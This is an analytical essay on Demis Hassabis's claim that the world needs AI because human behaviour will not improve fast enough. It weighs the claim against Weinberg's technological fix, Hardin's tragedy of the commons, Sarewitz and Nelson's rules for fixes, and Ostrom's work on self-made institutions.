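# Demis Hassabis's argument that AI is needed because human behaviour will not improve fast enough

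## What Hassabis said and how the argument runs

Demis Hassabis, the British scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has argued since at least 2018 that solving the world's largest problems requires a great improvement in either human behaviour or technology. He does not expect behaviour to improve that much soon, so he concludes that the world needs AI. He has made the argument briefly, in talks and interviews. It bears on an old dispute about whether inventions can substitute for better behaviour, and a newer one about whether people who cooperate badly can build AI safely.

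Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who finished school two years early, coded the simulation game *Theme Park* at 17 and founded the video-game company Elixir Studios after Cambridge, according to Edge's short biography *Demis Hassabis*. He then took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. He and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Two years later, its program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, about a decade earlier than experts had expected, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*. In 2024 Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

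Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive when he made the 2018 statement, and he ran the company, by then called Google DeepMind, until August 2026. He then became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would keep leading Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to find drugs, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" and to influence what comes next.

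### The 2018 statement

Hassabis made the statement in September 2018 at the Economist Innovation Summit in London. TechRepublic, a technology news site, reported it, and VSoft Systems reposted the report as *Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis* (2018). He began by saying he would be "very pessimistic about the world" if something like AI were not on its way. His reason was that progress on climate change, sustainability, "mass inequality", disease and healthcare is nowhere near fast enough, and that inequality is getting worse.

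Hassabis then said that the world needs either "an exponential improvement in human behavior", meaning less selfishness and short-termism and more collaboration and generosity, or "an exponential improvement in technology". Judging by the geopolitics of the day, he did not expect that improvement in behaviour any time soon. He concluded, "That's why we need a quantum leap in technology like AI."

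Hassabis used "exponential improvement" for both human behaviour and technology, and "quantum leap", meaning a sudden large jump, for technology alone. Neither phrase is a measurement. Generosity has no unit, and it is hard to say what exponential growth in it would mean, so the fair paraphrase is probably "very much better, and quickly". The word "like" in "technology like AI" leaves open whether AI is the only technology that would do or just the best example he had. The line that AI will save us from ourselves is TechRepublic's heading over the passage and does not appear among the remarks it quoted.

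Two of the failings he named have fairly exact meanings. Collaboration often breaks down in what social scientists call a collective action problem, where everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each person does better by leaving the work to others. Suppose five people share a kitchen. They would all rather have it clean, and keeping it clean takes little work if everyone washes up. But each of them is better off still if the other four do it, so the dishes pile up, which none of them wanted.

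Short-termism is giving too little weight to later harms and benefits, including those that affect people not yet born. Suppose a family knows its roof has a small leak but spends the repair money on a holiday, and three winters later the beams are rotten. If the family has sold the house by then, the new owners must pay for the repairs, though they had no say in the decision. Climate change involves both failings. A country that burns coal gets all the electricity immediately, while the warming affects every other country and people born long afterwards.

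The kitchen example also shows that "human behaviour" is ambiguous. Hassabis did not say whether better behaviour includes better institutions, and this makes a large difference. The five could become more considerate, or they could stay just as selfish but wash up because they had agreed on a rota with a small fine. Such a rota is a very small institution: a lasting set of rules, with ways of enforcing them, that changes what people have reason to do. Most of Hassabis's 2018 list is about character traits, such as selfishness and generosity. But the only evidence he gave for his pessimism was geopolitics, where institutions plausibly matter at least as much as anyone's character.

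Hassabis singled out AI among technologies because he saw it as a tool for making others. He said Go has more possible moves than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer can try them all, and a program that plays well has to find good moves without checking most of the possibilities. He argued that much of science has the same structure. A chemist looking for a drug or a new material tests the properties of one combination of compounds after another. His example was a room-temperature superconductor, which would carry electricity without loss and without deep cooling. Scientists have hypothesised that one exists, but nobody knew which compound it would be. A system that could search compounds as AlphaGo searched moves might find it.

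In 2018 Hassabis expected Nobel-winning breakthroughs in some of these fields within ten years, and his own prize came after six. In the same talk he said that deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, was far from enough to produce a general intelligence. The general intelligence he was partly counting on would first need perhaps half a dozen or a dozen more breakthroughs of that size.

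### How the idea has changed since

Hassabis gave the fullest later version of the argument in an April 2025 interview for *Time* (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Perrigo asked him for the best case if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Hassabis spoke of curing perhaps all diseases and finding new sources of energy, then used climate as his example. He did not think people would solve it "in any other way, other than more technology", including technology developed with AI's help, because he did not think collective action would come together quickly enough to make a meaningful difference.

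He then repeated his counterfactual from 2018, saying he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. "It's almost like the cavalry," he added. "I think we need the cavalry today." The comparison fits his argument because the cavalry in old Westerns arrives at the last moment and saves people who could not have saved themselves, without their having to become better people first. It is misleading, though, because the cavalry comes from outside, whereas AI comes from the same companies and states whose conduct he had complained about. He partly acknowledged this when he made his optimism depend on building AI "correctly".

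His complaint about behaviour had become narrower by then. In 2018 he had found fault with human selfishness in general. In 2025 he made a forecast about the speed of collective action on a single problem, which is a good deal easier to defend, because it implies nothing about human nature and anyone can check it against the record of emissions and treaties. (Two months earlier, when Axios (2025) interviewed him in Paris, he had used the same example, "Just look at climate", to explain why countries would struggle to agree on rules for AI.)

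Hassabis also came to treat inequality, one of the five problems on his 2018 list, as partly a matter for politics. Perrigo objected that some people would still control the wealth in a world of AGI. Hassabis answered that what he calls radical abundance, where energy and materials are so cheap that they no longer limit people, would remove a major source of inequality and conflict. But he thought that people would probably still want power, and that this "has to be addressed politically".

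In June 2026 McDowell (2026) published a conversation Hassabis had at Stanford University, in which he repeated the counterfactual in a milder form. He said that climate, energy and disease "will be helped by AI, I'm sure of it", and that he would be "much more worried" about them if he did not think something like AI was coming. A little later he called himself a big believer in human ingenuity and said that humanity had always figured things out at critical moments.

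That remark is consistent with the pessimism of 2018, though the two seem at odds. A person can trust human ingenuity and still doubt that people will be generous, and the whole argument more or less rests on both assumptions.

Hassabis did not complain of selfishness or set better technology against better behaviour in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the essay he published in mid-July 2026. He wrote that AI "will help us solve some of the biggest problems society faces", and gave drug discovery, clean energy and new materials as examples. He did mention poor cooperation, but as a danger to the AI project itself, in the race between companies and between countries. His remedy was a standards body that would test the most advanced models, a proposal that Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. He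 also wrote that questions about values and purpose "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone".

His silence is weak evidence that he changed his mind. He had repeated the counterfactual only weeks before the essay, which argued for testing AI models, and a complaint about human nature would not have strengthened that argument. He has since kept to the same middle position. In October 2026, by then as chair, he called for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

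Over these eight years, Hassabis has consistently believed that the outlook on climate and disease would be much darker without AI. His view of what is wrong with people has changed. He pointed to their character in 2018, the pace of collective action in 2025 and rivalry over AI in 2026. He posed the sharp choice between two kinds of improvement only in 2018, though his 2025 remarks on climate echoed it.

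### The five premises

Hassabis never laid the argument out step by step. Doing so takes five premises, and he supplied only some of them.

| Step | Content | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The world is not solving its largest problems fast enough. | His, almost word for word (2018) |
| Premise 2 | Only much better behaviour or much better technology could solve them. | The either/or is his (2018); the word "only" is supplied |
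| Premise 3 | Human behaviour will not improve that much in time. | His (2018, and of climate in 2025); "in time" sharpens his "any time soon" |
| Premise 4 | AI can supply the better technology in time, and nothing less can. | The first half is his; the second half is supplied |
| Premise 5 | People can have AI safely without the better behaviour that seems out of reach. | Supplied |
| Conclusion | The world needs AI. | His (2018), as a need for "technology like AI" |

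The core of the argument is a disjunctive syllogism, which starts from two options, rules out the first and concludes the second. In the steps below, S stands for "people solve the large problems in time", B for "behaviour becomes much better in time", T for "technology becomes much better in time" and A for "advanced AI arrives".

1. S only if B or T (premise 2).
2. Not B (premise 3).
3. So S only if T.
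4. T only if A (the second half of premise 4).
5. So S only if A.

Premise 1 supports the first line, because if the world were already solving its problems fast enough, it would need neither improvement. The inference is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the last line, and a critic has to find fault with a premise.

The last line, that people will not solve these problems without AI, is also weaker than it may look, because it is compatible with their not solving them with AI either. To conclude that AI will solve them, Hassabis also needs the first half of premise 4 and a further assumption, that the technology is enough once it exists. A design for a cheap, clean power station cuts no emissions if nobody builds it. The either/or of 2018 suggests that each branch would be enough by itself. Much of its persuasive force comes from that suggestion, but the formal argument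 doesn't need it. If a problem requires both better behaviour and better technology, premise 3 implies that nobody will solve it in time, whatever happens in AI.

A second difficulty is how much improvement "much better" means. Hassabis set the standard at exponential improvement. By that standard, premise 3 is very plausible, since hardly anyone expects people to become exponentially more generous. But premise 2 is doubtful, because a modest improvement in behaviour, perhaps together with modest technical progress, might be enough for some of the problems. With a lower standard, premise 2 becomes plausible, but it is much less obvious that people cannot improve that much, as premise 3 claims. The argument works only if a single standard makes both premises true, and that standard may well differ between problems as unlike as slowing climate change and curing Alzheimer's disease.

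Line 3 supports only a need for better technology. A reader could agree with everything up to that point and want to spend the money on batteries, vaccines and nuclear fusion. The step to AI depends on the words "nothing less can", which Hassabis did not say. In 2018 he said "technology like AI", and in 2025 he said "more technology", with AI-assisted technologies as one part.

Hassabis offers AI's generality as a reason to rank it above other technologies. He recalled at Stanford that DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He also speaks of "root-node problems", meaning scientific problems whose solution opens the way to many others. Protein structure was one, since a biologist who has the structure can go straight to work on a drug. If AI speeds up work on many root-node problems at once, it may well be the best single investment.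 But to show that AI is indispensable, one would have to show that the batteries and the vaccines would come too late without it.

Premise 5 is needed when the conclusion turns into advice. "The world needs AI" gives people a reason to build it only if they can do so without causing more harm than the original problems would, just as a patient who needs an operation may still be right to refuse it from a surgeon whose hands shake. Hassabis is well aware of this condition, and told Perrigo that the question of international standards and cooperation keeps him up at night. But in 2018 he did not expect collaboration to improve any time soon. If safe AI depends on collaboration, premise 3 counts against premise 5.

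### Four readings

The word "need" is ambiguous, so people can understand the argument as making at least four different claims: that AI would help, that AI is necessary, that AI can replace moral progress, or that the world needs AI soon.

Hassabis has said without reservation on each of these occasions that AI would help. This is also the least controversial of the four claims, because someone who thinks treaties and carbon taxes matter far more than AI can still welcome a better battery.

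The evidence that Hassabis considers AI necessary is more mixed. He concluded in 2018 that "we need" the leap in technology, and he has said that the climate problem has no other solution, but there he was referring to technology, with AI as a part of it. His other statements are comparative. His remark that he would be "much more worried" without AI suggests he believes it improves the odds, perhaps by a lot, but he may think the odds without it are poor rather than zero. On balance, his words support a strong claim about technology on climate and a weaker one about AI. The July 2026 essay contains only the claim that AI will help.

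Moral progress is lasting improvement in how people treat one another, in their values, or in the rules they live by. In the 2018 statement, Hassabis does treat technology as a substitute for better conduct in solving the listed problems. This is usually called a technological fix, which means solving a social problem with a device or technique so that people need not change their values or habits much. But a fix replaces only one effect of good conduct. A lock, for example, can protect one house from theft, but it doesn't make the neighbours more honest.

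Hassabis's own statements do not go as far as the general claim that AI can replace moral progress, and several count against it. He treated the desire for power as a matter for politics. He told Perrigo that people would need "a new philosophy of how to live". In the 2026 essay, he wanted every part of society to help decide what values to live by. The closest the 2018 record comes to the general claim is TechRepublic's heading about saving us from ourselves and its reporter's interpretation that AI can offset the worst effects of greed and selfishness.

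Hassabis has sounded urgent about the world's need for AI. In 2018 he said that progress was not fast enough, and in 2025 that the world needed the cavalry "today". But it is hard to say which AI he meant. At Stanford he said that, with a magic wand, he would have had researchers build AGI slowly, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, even if it then arrived perhaps ten years later. The world would not have had to wait for the benefits, he explained, because the same researchers could meanwhile have used parts of the work for specialised systems, "more AlphaFolds", and cured diseases with those. This is a significant qualification, given that he also expects AGI around 2030. His argument is urgent about tools for finding drugs, materials and sources of energy, and on his own account people could have had such tools without hurrying towards AGI.

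## When technology can stand in for a change in behaviour

In 1966 the American physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, asked how far engineers could solve social problems that reformers had tried to solve by changing people. He had begun using the phrase "technological fix" the year before, and *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) credits him with making it common. Hassabis's 2018 argument closely resembles Weinberg's, but Weinberg gave more of his reasons and conceded more to his critics.

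### Weinberg's case for the fix

Weinberg (1966) suggested in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that a technological fix could succeed by removing a social problem without any change in people's attitudes, or by altering the problem so that people could solve it more easily. A vaccine that wipes out a disease removes the problem. A burglar alarm, one of his later examples, makes burglary riskier but does not address the poverty behind it.

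He called the alternative "social engineering", by which he meant using law, education, morals or organisation to change what people have reason to do. The term covers institutions as well as character. In the shared kitchen, the rota with its fine and an appeal to everyone's better nature would both be social engineering, while buying a dishwasher would be a fix.

Weinberg thought devices were easier because they depend on fewer decisions. He argued that a social problem exists because many people individually behave badly, and solving it means persuading many of them to give up something now for a later benefit to society. By contrast, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the scientists was fairly simple. Weinberg also thought technical success was easier to recognise, because engineers can tell whether a reactor runs, but nobody can say exactly when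 a city has been renewed or its air is clean enough.

Weinberg made the same point about energy in *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), the published version of a 1977 talk. A power company can make one large plant more efficient without its customers noticing, but reducing demand requires persuading millions of people to switch off lights and insulate their homes.

Weinberg's most instructive example is probably the intrauterine device (IUD) for birth control. A woman has to remember the pill every day, but she only has to decide once to have an IUD fitted. The device still requires a decision, but people need much less motivation, and for less time. Weinberg admitted that it did less where men measured their manliness by the number of their children. He also borrowed an example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who held that safer cars would cut road deaths faster than teaching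 people to drive carefully. Such cars protect their passengers in a crash even when the driver is drunk.

Some of Weinberg's other examples have aged badly. He had little doubt that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants would be desalinating seawater on many dry coasts. He later expanded the idea into industrial complexes built around reactors, but Johnston records that the Johnson administration did not pursue it. Weinberg saw it as an advantage that a big technical project needs only a few people's agreement, but this also means that a few people can reject it.

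### How far Hassabis follows him

Weinberg and Hassabis begin with much the same complaint. Weinberg said that people won't sacrifice a present gain for a later social one, and Hassabis said that they are selfish and short-termist. But Weinberg went on to claim only that changing behaviour is slower and harder than building a device, whereas Hassabis said that behaviour would not improve enough any time soon. Weinberg's claim is a good reason to try the device first, but it doesn't show that only a device will work, which is what premises 2 and 3 together imply.

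Weinberg expected technology to succeed because only a small number of people must agree to it, while Hassabis expects it to succeed because AI can search enormous numbers of possibilities. But a search produces only a design, and even existing cures sometimes go unused. Hassabis's argument is also harder to check, because he was recommending a tool for finding devices that nobody has designed yet, whereas Weinberg usually had a particular device in mind and readers could ask whether it would work.

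Hassabis and Weinberg differ most in their conclusions. In 2018 Hassabis presented better behaviour and better technology as alternatives, while Weinberg concluded by wanting both. Weinberg agreed with his critics that technological fixes fail to address the underlying problem, create new problems and need social action to put them into effect. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he wrote. He thought technology gives reformers more options and, above all, more time. Hassabis came closer to this position in 2025, when he said that politics would have to deal with the desire for power.

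Weinberg's most daring example was the hydrogen bomb, which he suggested was the nearest thing to a quick fix for war because it frightened leaders into peace without making them any kinder. Yet he called this peace "metastable", meaning that a large enough disturbance could end it. An attacker still had a great advantage, and the gap between rich and poor nations remained. To remedy these weaknesses, he proposed two further fixes in 1966, civil defence and cheap nuclear energy.

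By 1977 Weinberg no longer thought that would be enough. He expected technical measures to stop small groups from stealing nuclear material, but not to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb, which he wrote would require new political and institutional mechanisms. Nuclear energy had been his prime example of a technology that spares people a difficult social change, but he now thought even peaceful reactors needed an exceptionally long-lasting institution to guard them for centuries. He compared the guardians to the professionals who have looked after the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

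### Problems with no technical solution

Garrett Hardin, an American biologist whom Weinberg had met in California in 1966, also started from nuclear weapons but drew the opposite lesson, that some problems have no technical solution. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) cites the scientists Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York's judgement that the arms race had no technical solution, since each side kept gaining military power and losing security. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that needs new scientific methods but "little or nothing in the way of change in human values", which is almost exactly Weinberg's fix in its stronger form.

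His simplest case is tick-tack-toe (noughts and crosses). No technique will win it against an opponent who understands the game perfectly. A player who hits the opponent or falsifies the score is no longer playing the game.

Hardin's main example is a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds one animal gets nearly all of its value, which Hardin sets at +1. The damage from overgrazing falls on all the herdsmen together, so the owner bears only a fraction of it. If the total damage is *c* and there are *N* herdsmen, the owner's net gain is

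1 − *c*/*N*,

which is positive whenever *c* is smaller than *N*. With ten herdsmen, it pays to add an animal even if it does five times as much damage as it is worth, because the owner gains 1 and loses only 0.5. Every herdsman can do the same sum, and between them they ruin the pasture.

Suppose a scientist now breeds a grass that feeds twice as many cattle. The herdsmen are better off for a while, but each still gains by adding another animal, so they keep adding them until they reach the new limit. This is why Hardin thought that new strains of wheat and farming the seas could not solve the problem of population growth. He argued that even unlimited energy would not solve it, because people would then have to get rid of the heat.

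The argument is strong against inventions that only enlarge a shared resource. It is much weaker against inventions that change what each person gains. On pollution, Hardin himself wanted laws or taxes that would make it cheaper for a factory to treat its waste than to dump it. An invention that made treatment cheaper than dumping would do the same without a law, and solar power has begun to have that effect on coal in some places. (Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, later gave a different answer to Hardin, that herdsmen often make and enforce rules of their own.)

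Population growth, the problem Hardin chose, has also turned out differently from what he expected. He pointed out in 1968 that no prosperous population had had a growth rate of zero for long, and today several, including Japan's, are shrinking. Contraception surely helped, but so did a change in how many children people wanted, so this case fully supports neither Hardin nor Weinberg.

Hardin's class of problems with no technical solution still matters for Hassabis's list, because some conflicts, like tick-tack-toe, are zero-sum. A drug can cure one patient without taking anything from another, but no technique can make two countries each stronger than the other, or make everyone richer than their neighbours.

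### Three rules for judging a fix

Weinberg had hoped for a general method of spotting which problems would yield to a fix. Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, and the economist Richard Nelson came closer to one in December 2008, in a *Nature* article whose argument Sarewitz's university summarised in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They gave three rules:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
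2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

They contrasted vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in what they called America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. Learning to read depends on many things that a product can't contain, and a method that works with one teacher and class may fail with the next.

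The results of vaccination are also clear enough that doctors, parents, insurers and schools can act together, although some people have opposed vaccines on moral or practical grounds from the start. No method of teaching reading has that level of agreement. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

The third rule is perhaps the least intuitive, since it favours improving what already works over discovering why a problem occurs. The first vaccine came more than two centuries ago from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and researchers have built on it ever since. In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, the political scientist Roger Pielke applied the rules to the pandemic and explained the speed of the Covid vaccines partly by the decades of earlier work on messenger RNA. He also noted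 that success can make the benefit harder to see, because people who have never met anyone with polio have to take the value of the vaccine on trust.

Sarewitz and Nelson thought research on a problem that fails their rules could still be worthwhile, but that its supporters should describe it honestly, as exploration that might succeed in the long term and might well fail. The table applies their rules to three items on Hassabis's list, with disease divided in two. The entries are inferences from the rules, because Sarewitz and Nelson's own test cases were vaccination and reading.

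| Problem | Can a technology embody the solution? | Are the criteria clear? | Is there a core to improve? | Prospect of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Often, as with a vaccine | Yes: cases and deaths | Often | Good |
| Disease with many or poorly understood causes, such as Alzheimer's | Not reliably so far | Partly: trials can measure decline, but doctors may dispute how much a small benefit matters | Limited | Uncertain, and probably slow |
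| Climate change | Largely for electricity, if clean plants replace coal; less so for farming | Yes for emissions; no for fair costs and acceptable risks | Yes for solar panels, batteries and reactors; no for commercial fusion | Good in parts, unclear overall |
| Inequality | No: it depends heavily on ownership, pay and tax | No: people disagree about which gaps are unjust | No | Poor |

The rules work best on disease, but only once it is divided into separate problems, because the word "disease" covers thousands of them. Climate change is the hardest to judge. A clean power station embodies a solution to the emissions of the coal plant it replaces, but emissions don't fall if a country builds it and keeps burning the coal. The rules also don't specify how much of the problem a technology must cover before it "largely" embodies the solution, so someone who thinks mainly of electricity will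 expect a technological fix, while someone who also considers cattle, cement and forests may not.

Weinberg's example of mass production helps show why technology can't stand in for a change in behaviour when the problem is inequality. He argued that mass production had made poverty tractable by producing more than enough for everyone, even though distribution was still unfair by Marxist standards. But technology can reduce poverty without reducing inequality. If one family earns $10,000 and another $100,000, and a new technology doubles both incomes, the poorer family is much better off, but the gap between them grows from $90,000 to $180,000.

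The benefits of new technology may not be spread evenly. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, used military and medical examples to argue that innovations in unequal societies could plausibly tend to favour people who are already affluent and powerful. Showing that this tendency is plausible does not establish it, and they acknowledged that research sometimes has the opposite effect. But it is reason enough not to assume by default that technology will remedy inequality.

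AI is hard to test against the rules. Pielke thought it met them poorly because it was unclear what problem AI was solving or whether it worked as expected. His doubt was fair for AI in general when he wrote during the pandemic, but it is less fair for particular uses. AlphaFold addressed a well-defined problem, and scientists could check its predictions against protein structures measured in the laboratory.

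AI might well weaken the third rule. Sarewitz and Nelson were generalising from research done by people, for whom a new technical core is rare and slow to arrive, and Hassabis is betting that AI will make such breakthroughs more common. The other two rules depend more on the problem than on who does the research. Faster research doesn't turn inequality into a problem that a device can solve, and it doesn't make people agree on what a fair distribution would be.

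### Solutionism and the case for partial relief

Critics of the technological fix think the mistake often lies in how the problem is defined. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the term "solutionism" for this mistake in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He argues that enthusiasts redefine a problem to suit the tool they have, then report success on the redefined version.

Weinberg gave a clear example decades earlier. In August 1965, after police treated a Black motorist harshly, people in the Watts district of Los Angeles rioted for a week. Johnston found letters in which Weinberg, starting two days after the riots ended, urged officials to put air conditioners in slum housing, because riots seemed to happen in the hottest weather. He estimated the cost at $40 million for about 150,000 homes. He called personal discomfort one of the roots of the trouble. Engineers could reduce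 that discomfort, but his proposal did nothing about the racism and poverty.

The philosopher Arne Naess made a similar objection from the early 1970s. By Johnston's account, he argued that technological solutions to environmental problems looked reasonable largely because people had framed the problems narrowly. Weinberg had noticed the same tendency and approved of it. He wrote in 1966 that a neat solution helps people to focus on a problem, and doubted that they would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available. He may have been right that a possible solution makes people pay attention, but they will also tend to overlook problems, or parts of problems, that have no technological solution yet.

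The charge has limited force against Hassabis on disease. Cancer is a real problem, and a new drug would treat it rather than solve an easier problem in its place. The charge is stronger on climate, where the goal of finding a better material can quietly replace the goal of ending the use of coal. It is strongest on inequality, if making everything cheap comes to be treated as a substitute for sharing things fairly.

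Defenders of technological fixes reply that partial relief now is better than a complete cure that never comes. Weinberg made this argument about Watts, where he wanted to prevent riots long enough to give deeper social changes a chance. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* attributes to him the general idea of easing pain while people work out fuller solutions. Newberry, in *Technological Fix*, notes that the sociologist Amitai Etzioni also argued, in 1968, for treating the symptoms of pressing social problems with technology.

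The reply is convincing for someone in pain. It would be cruel to withhold a safer car from drunk drivers and their passengers until everyone has learned to drink responsibly. Weinberg pointed out that the alternative, trying to remake society, has also done great harm, and he gave Marxism as his example. He accepted that people would always live in what he called a "band-aid society", putting one small remedy on top of another.

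The extra time a technological fix provides is useful only if people use it to change their behaviour. By making the problem bearable, a fix can reduce the pressure for a deeper change, which may then never come. Hassabis's pessimism strengthens this worry, because the less people are likely to improve, the less they will do with the extra years. His phrase "any time soon" leaves room for improvement later, so his argument can survive the objection, but he then has to hope that behaviour will eventually improve enough.

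Johnston observes that Weinberg's definition of a fix kept shifting between a temporary measure that allowed time for social reform and one that made social reform unnecessary. The case for partial relief supports only the temporary kind. Applied to Hassabis, it is a good argument that AI would help, but it gives almost no support to the idea that AI could replace moral progress.

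## Whether better behaviour and better technology are the only two routes

Premise 2 allows only two routes, much better behaviour and much better technology. The rota in the shared kitchen suggests that institutions may be a third, since it got the dishes done without making people kinder. If institutions can solve larger problems in the same way, then technology is not the only option even if people do not become kinder.

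### Ten neighbours and a flood wall

Suppose ten neighbours live beside a river, and each can pay 10 to build one section of a flood wall. Every section is worth 3 to each of the ten. A neighbour who pays alone gets back 3, and so loses 7. If all ten pay, each gets back 30, and so gains 20.

A selfish neighbour still won't pay, because paying leaves them 7 worse off whatever the others do. If the other nine build their sections, for example, the tenth gains 27 by doing nothing and only 20 by joining in. Ten selfish neighbours therefore build nothing, and each misses out on a gain of 20.

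There are three ways to make paying worthwhile:

1. A cheaper building method brings the cost of a section below 3. Each neighbour then gains by paying, even alone.
2. The neighbours care about one another. A section gives the other nine people 3 each, or 27 in total. If a neighbour counts each other person's gain at a fraction *w* of their own, paying is worthwhile when 27*w* is more than 7, so *w* must be more than 7/27, or about 0.26.
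3. A rule imposes a fine of more than 7 on anyone who does not pay.

None of these requires people to be saints. Here they need to value a neighbour's gain only about a quarter as much as their own, whereas a saint might value the two equally. The fine works even on people who care nothing for their neighbours. They would also have good reason to vote for it, because a rule that binds all ten leaves each of them 20 better off, and nobody pays the fine if everyone pays for a section.

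The neighbours can also combine the three. If a section costs *c* and the fine is *f*, paying is worthwhile when

*c* < 3 + 27*w* + *f*.

Suppose engineers halve the cost to 5, which leaves a gap of 2. If the neighbours value one another's gains at only a twentieth as much as their own, this closes 1.35 of the gap, and a fine of 1 closes the rest. None of these changes would have been enough alone. This supports the earlier doubt about the word "much" in premise 2.

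Enforcing rules costs money. An inspector who charges 50 would take 5 from each neighbour, which still leaves them 15 better off. Weak enforcement is a more serious problem. If the inspector catches non-payers only one time in sixteen, the fine has to be more than 112 (16 × 7) to deter someone who goes by the average cost, and somebody needs the power to collect it.

### Rules that people make for themselves

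Hardin's herdsmen faced much the same incentives. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, studied how real herdsmen, fishers and farmers deal with them. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, she objected that the usual models treat people who share a resource like prisoners kept apart by investigators. Fishers can talk to each other and change their rules.

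Ostrom quoted the economist Robert Sugden's complaint that his colleagues imagined government "like the US Cavalry in a good Western", riding in to solve problems that people supposedly could not solve themselves. Hassabis later used the same image for AI, and Ostrom's evidence is a reason to be wary of it for both government and AI.

Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had no organisation. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. In Nepal, where researchers eventually gathered data on 229 systems, farmer-run systems tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair than government-run ones. The case studies show that success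 is fairly common, but not how often people succeed in general, because scholars may prefer to write about groups that lasted.

Ostrom had hoped to identify the particular rules that worked, but there were far too many. Her team counted 112 different rules about what users could do, such as where, when and how they could harvest. She looked instead for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. In their updated form there are eight:

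1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Users, or monitors who answer to them, check the state of the resource and how much each person takes.
5. Penalties start very low and increase for repeat offenders.
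6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organisation manage it.

According to Ostrom, a later review of more than 100 studies that tested the principles found that two-thirds supported them. No principle calls for unusual generosity. The fifth principle suggests that the flood-wall fine is cruder than the penalties people use in practice. Ostrom's team found no group that threatened to end cooperation for good after a single offence, though theorists had often assumed that groups would need this threat.

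Laboratory experiments helped separate the effects of talking and punishing. In one series, eight people shared a resource and earned the most as a group if they put in 36 tokens in total. Theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and players who could not communicate overused the resource even more. When players could fine each other but not talk, they fined so much that the cost used up much of their gains. Groups that talked first and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the best possible return.

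A rule imposed from outside can do harm. In a Colombian field experiment that Ostrom describes, villagers made decisions about using a forest. Some had a limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, while others had no limit but could talk face to face. The villagers with the limit took more. So the third route works only if the rules are designed well, and this seems most likely when the people who must follow them have a say.

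Ostrom did not think this route was always available. She noted that many groups had failed, and that the gloomy predictions were roughly right when people did not know one another and could not communicate. This is largely true of most pairs of people on Earth, so a Nepalese canal is a risky basis for conclusions about the climate.

### Rules that protect later generations

Selfish neighbours would vote for the fine because they benefit from the wall themselves. Short-termism is a harder case, because people who are not yet born can't vote or bargain.

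In a 2014 *Nature* paper, *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues put people into groups of five, which they called generations. Each generation had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. There was an 80% chance that another generation would follow, but the current one earned most by emptying the pool.

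When each person decided alone, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. Even so, of the 18 pools in games that went on to a second generation, only 4 survived the first, and none was left by the fourth. The experimenters then had the five members vote on how much to take, and gave each member the median, or middle, amount. With voting, all 20 pools survived until the games ended.

A rough calculation can estimate the effect of the rule alone. Suppose cooperative people take 10 and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, one person taking 20 brings the total to 60 and destroys the pool, so it survives only if all five cooperate. If 68% of people cooperate, the probability of survival is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With a vote, three cooperators out of five are enough, so the same rate of cooperation gives a probability of about 81%. Behaviour also improved under voting, with the share who chose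 10 or less rising to 88%, which brings the probability to almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues think this was because many people are willing to hold back if they know that others must do so too.

Voting could protect the pool only if a majority of voters cared about later generations. Five selfish voters would have emptied it. In the experiment, most players already cared before anyone voted, and the vote stopped the minority from overriding them. Punishment among members of the same generation seems to be less reliable. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tested it in a similar game and found that it only partly sustained cooperation.

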